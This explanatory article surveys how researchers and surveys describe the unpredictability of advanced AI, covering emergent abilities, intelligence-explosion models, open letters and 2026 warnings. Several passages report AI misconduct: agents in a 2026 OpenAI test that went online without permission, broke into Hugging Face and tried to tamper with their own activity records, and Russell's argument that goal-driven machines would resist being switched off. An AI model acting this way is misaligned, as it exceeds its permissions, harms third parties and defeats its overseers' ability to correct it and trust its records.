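# Unpredictable consequences of advanced AI as a worry of leading researchers, and how surveys have recorded it

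## What "unpredictable" means here, and how surveys measure concern

The fear that people might lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing raised it in 1951, and a few researchers returned to it over the next decades. It reached a wide public in May 2023, when hundreds of experts in artificial intelligence (AI) and other well-known figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who give such warnings often argue that nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do. Surveys can help show whether this unpredictability is the main worry of leading AI researchers only if respondents mean the same thing by it, and they may well not. "Unpredictable" has at least four meanings in the debate, and "leading researcher" has several too.

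### Four kinds of unpredictability

One kind of unpredictability is that developers often cannot tell in advance which skills a new model will have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of three-digit addition. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1 percent of these sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Yet as models grow, their average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve that developers can calculate in advance. Performance on a single task can change abruptly while the average changes slowly, because each task is a tiny part of what a model does. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a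 given day is harder to forecast than a season.

People can know how capable a system is without knowing how it will act. A chess fan, for example, may know how strong a computer is but not what it will play next. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. Yampolskiy gives a short proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. The proof rules out little more than complete prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that better-than-chance guesses remain possible.

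The result of a game may be easy to predict even when the individual moves are not. The article *Vingean uncertainty*, whose title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because a surprising move is probably a good one the observer missed if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

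The pace of progress is also unpredictable, in that people misjudge when advances will come. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, but it took about three. OpenAI released a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations, in September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

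The widest kind of unpredictability concerns what society will look like after advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A time traveller describing modern life to people in 1925 would have to go beyond listing inventions and explain social media, globalization and obesity to an audience most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. Vinge went further in 1993 and wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, that some things should stay foreseeable even then. He argued that competing agents would still respond to economic incentives, and that the values of whoever built the first superintelligence would shape the world that followed. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, most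 AI researchers (64 percent) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes.

### Fearing catastrophe without stressing unpredictability, and the reverse

Yudkowsky and Soares are about as afraid of AI as anyone, and their fear rests on a prediction. They think the order of future breakthroughs is as hard to forecast as the weather a month ahead, but that anyone can foresee the outcome, because nearly every route they can imagine leads to the same ruin. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2008, in *Belief in Intelligence*, where he wrote that when a friend drives him to the airport, he can't guess the turns but is still sure they will arrive.

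The airport case works because the passenger knows where the driver wants to go. Nobody can yet say with confidence what goals a superhuman AI would have, so a confident prediction of disaster depends on the claim that very different goals would lead such a system to behave in similar and dangerous ways. Without that claim, the system's actions and their results are both hard to foresee, which is a different worry. Yampolskiy's position is somewhere between the two. He starts from the premise that we can't foresee a system's acts, concludes that completely safe AI is therefore impossible, and has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.9 percent or more.

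The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the limits of foresight very seriously without making catastrophe their main concern. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can estimate existential risk from AI well enough for governments to act on the number. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, treats reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal and recommends resilience against catastrophic risks. It also warns that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that probabilities remain useful, partly because a public record shows who forecasts AI progress well. That seems right for questions that can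 be settled in a few years, but nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true.

The most popular number in the debate is p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. It doesn't measure how much anyone worries about unpredictability, because estimates of 5 and 95 percent are both confident predictions, and the person least sure whether the catastrophe will happen answers 50. People also differ on what counts as doom, by when, and whether the estimate assumes that someone builds very advanced AI. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave two estimates in 2023 that could each be called his p(doom): about 50 percent that humanity will have ruined its future for good within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20 percent that an AI takeover will happen.

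Grace and colleagues also asked a question that was closer to unpredictability. Of those who answered it, 69.1 percent thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. But respondents could expect surprises without worrying about them, since a surprise need not be harmful.

Surveys often ask about a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. Grace and colleagues say it is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". Such machines need only be feasible, even if no one adopts them. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a less demanding definition in a poll conducted in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical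 human". One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human is. Because the definitions differ, a forecast made under one should not be treated as a forecast under the other.

### Who counts as a leading researcher

Citations and prizes are the traditional ways to identify leading researchers, and both favor long careers. For one of the four groups they surveyed, Müller and Bostrom chose the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. These people were older and more senior than the average academic, and many were from the United States. Far fewer people have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

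Another test is a senior post at an AI company, such as those held by Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. People in these posts decide what to build next and know things outsiders do not, because they see systems before the public does. They also have products to sell, and some no longer publish much research.

The large surveys mostly select researchers who have published at top conferences. This is the most inclusive test, so the respondents include many people whom newspapers would not call leading. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey had worked in their area of AI for five years. There is some overlap with the researchers known for awards and citations. Yoshua Bengio, a highly cited Turing Award winner, was one of the survey's 2,778 respondents.

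The choice of respondents can change the results considerably. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out extremely bad for humanity, an "existential catastrophe". The most-cited authors gave an average of 8 percent, while attendees at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, most of whom did technical work toward that goal, gave an average of 24 percent.

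### How to read a survey figure

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which researchers choose whom to invite. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Engineers at companies that publish nothing were not on the list, so even a 100 percent response rate would not have captured their opinions.

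A low response rate can make a survey's results misleading if the people who answer differ from those who do not, an error called non-response bias. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65 percent of the people at the general-intelligence conferences, which they had organized or hosted, and from 10 percent of the members of the Greek AI association, most of whom had probably never heard of them. The pooled average for existential catastrophe was 18 percent. It would have been about 12 percent if all four groups had replied at the same rate and each group's average answer had stayed the same. This correction assumes that the people in each group who did not reply had similar views to those who did. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the bias by describing their survey only vaguely in the invitation and by offering $50 for a response. They looked for signs of bias and found none that would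 change the results much.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased rather than what it asks. For example, people give inconsistent answers to "By what year will the chance of HLMI reach 50 percent?" and "What is the chance of HLMI within 20 years?", even though both measure the same belief. Grace and colleagues therefore gave each form to a random half of their respondents. Müller and Bostrom avoided established terms such as "singularity", which might have associated the questionnaire with one camp.

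Researchers then summarize the answers with a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when all are put in order, and the mean is the sum divided by the number of people. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing, the median was 2040 and the mean 2081. The form excluded past years but accepted years up to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean four decades later without changing the median.

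Estimates of risk have the same lopsided shape. Suppose ten researchers state their p(doom), and the answers are 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80 percent. The median is 5 percent, but the two highest answers raise the mean to 14.2 percent. Four of the ten researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more. A newspaper could accurately report that the typical expert sees a 5 percent risk of doom, that experts on average put it at about one in seven, or that four in ten experts see at least a one-in-ten chance.

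Small changes also affect the three figures differently. If the most worried person says 99 percent instead of 80, the mean rises to 16.1 percent and the other two figures stay the same. If the newspaper leaves out answers of exactly 10 percent, the share drops from 40 percent to 20. This matters in real surveys because people often give round numbers, and Grace and colleagues describe one set of results both as "greater than" 10 percent and as 10 percent or higher. If the two people who answered 0 had thought the subject too silly to reply, the remaining eight would have a median of 7.5 percent and a mean of 17.75 percent, with half of them at 10 percent or more.

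None of the ten has said why they are worried, or whether unpredictability is part of the reason, so other evidence is needed. Researchers' published arguments give their reasons but don't show how many colleagues share them. Public statements show what named people are willing to sign, usually in a sentence or two. Surveys reach thousands of people who never sign statements, but their questions are fixed. Interviews let researchers say in their own words what worries them most, which is the most direct test of whether unpredictability comes first, but few people have time to conduct hundreds of them. Forecasting panels compare AI specialists with people who have a measured record of predicting world events, and some of the panels' shorter-range forecasts can already be checked against what happened.

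## Why researchers think advanced AI is hard to predict

### Machines that act before people understand them

The oldest of these arguments applies even to machines that are no smarter than people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in a lecture in December 1959. The best example of a learning machine at the time was a checkers program that reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat the person who had programmed it. He thought this refuted the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

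Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but worried that they would do so too late. An off switch does not help an operator who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because his body does not tell him what position he is in.

Wiener worried that a fast machine with the wrong purpose could do harm before people knew to stop it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also worried about machines trained to fight a nuclear war. Programmers would have to train them on war games because there were no real nuclear wars to use, and if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the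 machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

The best reply to Wiener's argument is that people can use fast machines to watch other fast machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept this for cybersecurity, where attacks and defenses could both move at the speed of AI. They doubt that it holds in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. They also say that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems. Wiener's argument applies only to actions that are both fast and hard to reverse. It supports building in pauses more than it supports expecting disaster, since a bottle factory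 that stops every month to count its stock can avoid bankrupting its owner through overproduction.

### AI that improves AI

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published a different argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building one early, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

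Part of Good's loop now exists. Chan and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winners Andrew Barto, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, cite figures from Anthropic. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In 2025 interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

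How fast the loop would run depends on a contest between two effects. Suppose AI does all AI research, and the software becomes twice as good. The same computers can then do the work of twice as many researchers, which speeds up progress. But the easy ideas have gone, which slows it down. Chan and colleagues write this as

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β),

where A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, λ is how much progress rises with extra research labor, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the "returns to research effort", or r. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before. If it is below 1, each takes longer.

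The table shows what this means if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate for training efficiency. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 7.6 years | 16 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.8 years | 4.5 months |
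| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.2 years | 39 days |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years | 11 days |

At r = 0.8, the next thousandfold improvement would take 30 years, while at r = 1.4 it would take about a month if nothing else slowed it.

Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Chan and colleagues use work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three subfields and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. But the widest of their 90 percent intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only one of the three excludes values below 1. The data come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent improvement in software may be the result of more computing power, and r may be lower. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could mean r is higher.

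Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's "unquestionably" therefore does not follow. They treat AI progress as a set of links, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the links' elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Existing algorithms also directly affect how hard the next improvement is to find. The process sustains its own acceleration only if this direct effect and the strength of the loop add up to more than 1. They roughly calculate that this would require one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The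 actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it has risen lately.

Limited computing power could also slow the loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress peters out if research labor and computing power are complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. Similarly, a restaurant with one oven gains little by hiring more cooks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result for tasks that only people can do: making AI cheaper to run can't produce an explosion if AI takes over those tasks too slowly. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a more general objection in *machine learning futures 6* (2016). Engineers have long used machine tools to make more precise machine tools, and soon exceeded the precision of any human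 hand, but physics still prevents them from making a perfectly precise part.

Even with r above 1, AI might improve more slowly than the equation implies. In the equation, A reaches infinity by a fixed date, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen unless the time needed to produce each generation of AI shrinks toward zero. If every generation needs a three-month training run, there can be only four generations a year, however large the improvements are. Ord also finds a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which the usual models leave out. Whether growth becomes infinite matters less to governments than to mathematicians, because a thousandfold improvement in a year would be alarming either way.

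These objections defeat Good's certainty that an explosion would come, but they make the pace of progress harder to forecast. His critics argued instead that an explosion depends on a threshold, and the evidence doesn't show for certain which side of it AI research will fall on. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that early gains in a system's ability to improve AI need not continue, so even a few fast generations wouldn't show which side it is on.

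### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, drew a darker conclusion from Good's loop. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described its arrival as "a point where our models must be discarded", and said that it might surprise even the researchers who caused it. Part of his reason was that a greater mind differs from a faster one. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might still never have a human insight, and people trying to imagine a greater mind could be in the same position.

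Vinge treated the event as partly predictable. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he hoped people could choose starting conditions that would make the outcome less hostile. If nothing beyond that point were foreseeable, nobody would have a reason to prefer one set of starting conditions to another. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, objected that people can at least rule out futures that would break the laws of physics.

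Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also uses chess to make his argument about the drive to the airport. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he writes that he plays too badly to tell Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win.

Programmers who build a superhuman chess player cannot work out its moves in their heads. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this limit Vinge's principle and extends it to AI systems that build their own successors. In Good's loop, each system would therefore have to approve the design of a smarter one without knowing exactly what the new system would do.

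Roman Yampolskiy turns the same thought into a short impossibility proof, but there is a gap in it because he assumes that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program on a second computer can predict all its moves and still be a terrible player. Arbital's version avoids this problem by specifying that the predictor has no help from a machine. Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular nontrivial way. But developers only need a method that works on their own programs, and engineers do prove things about individual programs that they have written with proof in mind.

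The chess example is a weaker guide to an AI's results than to its moves because, like the drive to the airport, it assumes that the goal is known, and because a chess program is confined to the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might play, but knows that it won't upset the board. AI agents have already done something close to that. Chan and colleagues describe an incident from 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

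Chess also involves no chance, unlike much of the world. AI Impacts, a research group, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, and no amount of intelligence would let a player predict the thirteenth bounce. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a review of the debate, describes two skeptics who argue that such limits on prediction also limit what intelligence can achieve. That goes a little too far, because a pinball player can keep the ball in play without foreseeing every bounce. But someone who is sure that a superhuman AI will achieve its goals needs to show that the world is more like chess than pinball, or that the AI could keep correcting its course.

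### Smooth averages and sudden skills

The arguments so far would apply to almost any very intelligent machine. Another comes from existing language models, whose average error falls smoothly as they get larger, while skills such as three-digit addition appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues think this combination leads companies to invest in larger models, because they can count on better overall performance, and then to release products whose particular skills and failures they could not list in advance.

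*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the small models' results. The paper gives examples in arithmetic, exam questions and several other kinds of task.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time will pass about 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent per digit, it will pass 17 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, 59 percent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays low and then rises sharply. When the researchers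 gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. They were also able to produce apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

This explains many of the jumps, but forecasting is still hard in practice because real tasks often have harsh scoring rules too. A computer program with one wrong character may not run. To forecast when a model will pass, a developer must still know how fast the hidden improvement will go, and that has proved difficult even with gentler measures. Schaeffer and others found in 2024 that forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests requires knowing how the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers will change, as well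 as the probability it gives to the right one. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to use smaller models to predict how larger ones would perform on particular tasks, and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases.

Trends across many tasks are steadier, but their pace can change. Chan and colleagues report that the research organization METR has measured the longest tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. That length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Over two years, the tasks would become 11 times longer at the older rate and 256 times longer at the newer one. Even the best systems also have odd gaps in their abilities. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's tests in debugging research code, including ones that experienced researchers can pass, though the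 researchers may need days.

### The view that society will set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's abilities can be surprising but doubt that its effects will be sudden. Their essay on AI as a "normal technology" distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products built with it, and the slow process by which organizations learn to use those products. In their best-known example, factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because replacing a steam engine with a motor changed little until they redesigned the building and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and power companies to adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there are dangerous and regulators are watching. Slow adoption would leave time to notice and correct problems.

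They also argue that people won't have to control a superhuman machine unaided. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and those who have to control AI will have AI to help them. They think people can control a system without predicting its every action. Engineers limit what a machine can reach, add fail-safes and audit the results, as they do with other complex systems whose behavior they can't fully predict.

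The main problem with this view is that AI companies can use a better model in their own research almost at once, while a hospital may take years to adopt a new system. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because it is mostly digital and has clear measures of success, and partly because the companies have strong competitive reasons to automate it. Some harms can also occur before a system is widely adopted, as when agents being tested inside one company broke into Hugging Face.

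The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, since scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could become far better at improving AI without becoming much better at most economically valuable work. The two sides disagree about whether AI can do catastrophic damage before society has adopted it widely. The history of electricity is little help on that question, because AI might design its own successors or break into other people's computer systems, and electric motors did nothing comparable.

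### Which kinds of unpredictability the arguments support

Ganguli and colleagues' evidence is about which skills a new model will have, and theirs is the best tested of the arguments. Wiener's argument, Vinge's principle and Yampolskiy's proof are about how a system will act, though Yudkowsky takes the same chess games as evidence that people can foresee the result. Good's loop is now the main reason to think the pace of progress is unpredictable, although Good himself was confident in his prediction. Vinge's argument is about what society will look like afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest against this argument, because institutions change slowly and partly in ways that people can foresee.

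Much of the fear of an intelligence explosion would remain even if forecasts were perfect. A government that knew exactly when AI progress would become ten times faster would still have to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries at its current speed.

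## What leading researchers have said in public

### Open letters from 2015 to 2025

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter about research on "robust and beneficial" AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI) and Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook and is now the best-known skeptic about AI catastrophe. The letter was easy to sign because it called for research on making AI systems do what people want and mentioned dangers only as "potential pitfalls". Its one remark about prediction was a hopeful one, that "we cannot predict what we might achieve" with AI's help and that an end to disease and poverty was conceivable.

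*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies refused. They complained of a race to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Later in the letter, they called for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The first phrase is about how AI systems will act, and the second is also about which skills they will turn out to have.

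The signatories also proposed that companies build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good, with more confidence required when the possible effects are larger. Under this rule, a company that can't foresee the effects of its next model would have to wait, even if nobody has shown that harm is likely. No other major letter comes as close to treating unpredictability as the central problem.

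But people could sign the letter for other reasons, since it also raised concerns about propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed and found that relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. The letter's notes cite a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who objected within days that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

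The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Bengio and Russell. LeCun refused to sign because he disagreed with its premise. Hinton, who soon became one of the best-known people warning about AI, didn't sign either. He still worked at Google, and when he left a few weeks later, he told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticize companies in public until he had left.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention prediction or how extinction would happen, so people could sign it whether they feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus or that AI would seize power by itself.

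In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, disagreed with the statement, though he respected many of the people who had signed it. He found their arguments vague, and they seemed to him to amount to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. This objection is especially hard to answer for people who worry about unpredictability, because they can't describe the disaster in detail if nobody can foresee what an AI will do. The chess argument is only a partial reply, because it assumes an opponent, and whether AI would be one is disputed.

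Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the statement came out. They argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology rather than the technology itself. If so, a statement signed by the heads of AI companies directs attention away from the people who most need watching.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". As in March 2023, those who want to build the technology would have to show that it is safe, but the signatories now asked for a ban with no fixed end date instead of a six-month pause.

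### What Hinton, Bengio and Russell say they do not know

Of the three, Hinton has said most plainly that he doesn't know what will happen. In October 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that "we're entering a period of great uncertainty", and that people usually get something wrong the first time they deal with it. When he won the Nobel Prize in Physics a year later, he said people had no experience of things smarter than themselves. On this view, the problem is a lack of precedent, which studying earlier technologies could not fully remedy.

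Bengio puts more stress on the lack of a method for making AI behave as its developers intend. In a July 2024 essay he called it a simple fact that nobody knows how to do this for an AI as capable as people, or more so. This concern is slightly different from unpredictability, because engineers with a reliable way to give an AI good intentions could accept not knowing its next move, as people do with a trusted doctor. Bengio thinks that without such a method, the uncertainty is itself a reason for precaution.

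In his best-known argument, from *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell predicted that a machine built to pursue a fixed objective would resist being switched off, whatever the objective, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. His remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them. Russell says nobody knows which objectives current systems have picked up in training. He has said that when he asked Microsoft researchers in 2023 whether GPT-4 had goals of its own, they told him they hadn't the faintest idea.

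Researchers who study how AI models work internally might one day answer Russell's question. Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing this work at Google DeepMind, said in September 2025 that he no longer saw a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what advanced AI systems are thinking. He still considered the work useful as one safeguard among several. His doubt matters because developers who can't predict an AI's behavior from outside might hope to read its plans instead.

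### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that it "is hard to predict exactly how much" the feedback loop of AI improving AI "will accelerate AI progress". They saw a real risk that AI's abilities would grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

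The signatories' argument depends on the pace of AI progress being unpredictable. Governments could plan for a speed-up if its date were known. Because it isn't, the signatories want the means of slowing down to exist in advance. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They explained that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

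People at competing companies supported that modest request. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, says the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence and staff of Google DeepMind signed too.

Seventy-six of them added personal comments, giving widely varying reasons. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz had spent three years working on tests of what AI can do and still called the recent pace "a shock". Both worry about unpredictability in the ordinary sense, though their jobs should have made them harder to surprise than most people. Leo Gao of OpenAI sounded more certain, and compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura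 Weidinger, also of Google, wrote that if AI would change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about introducing it, with assurances that it serves the public. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed partly so that everyone would know others saw a possible need for coordination.

Some of the same people soon went further on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no one is prepared" for what will follow if machines keep getting smarter this fast. Based on results inside the company, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its present speed until AI was improving itself, and he thought the jumps in capability over the next few years would probably be at least as large as those of the past three. According to People Matters' *OpenAI chief scientist urges extreme caution*, he also wrote that no company had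 solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was vaguer. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon said that Anthropic, a company known for caution, was racing because it believed that it was the only responsible developer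 and therefore had to get there first. Although gambling implies an uncertain outcome, Coxon was very confident about the technology itself, writing that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and added that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 percent, and CBS News (2026) and many other outlets put that figure in their headlines. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, notes that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the figure was about future systems without proper safeguards.

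Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", though he gave no number this time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere had broken into computer systems without permission during tests. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause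 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

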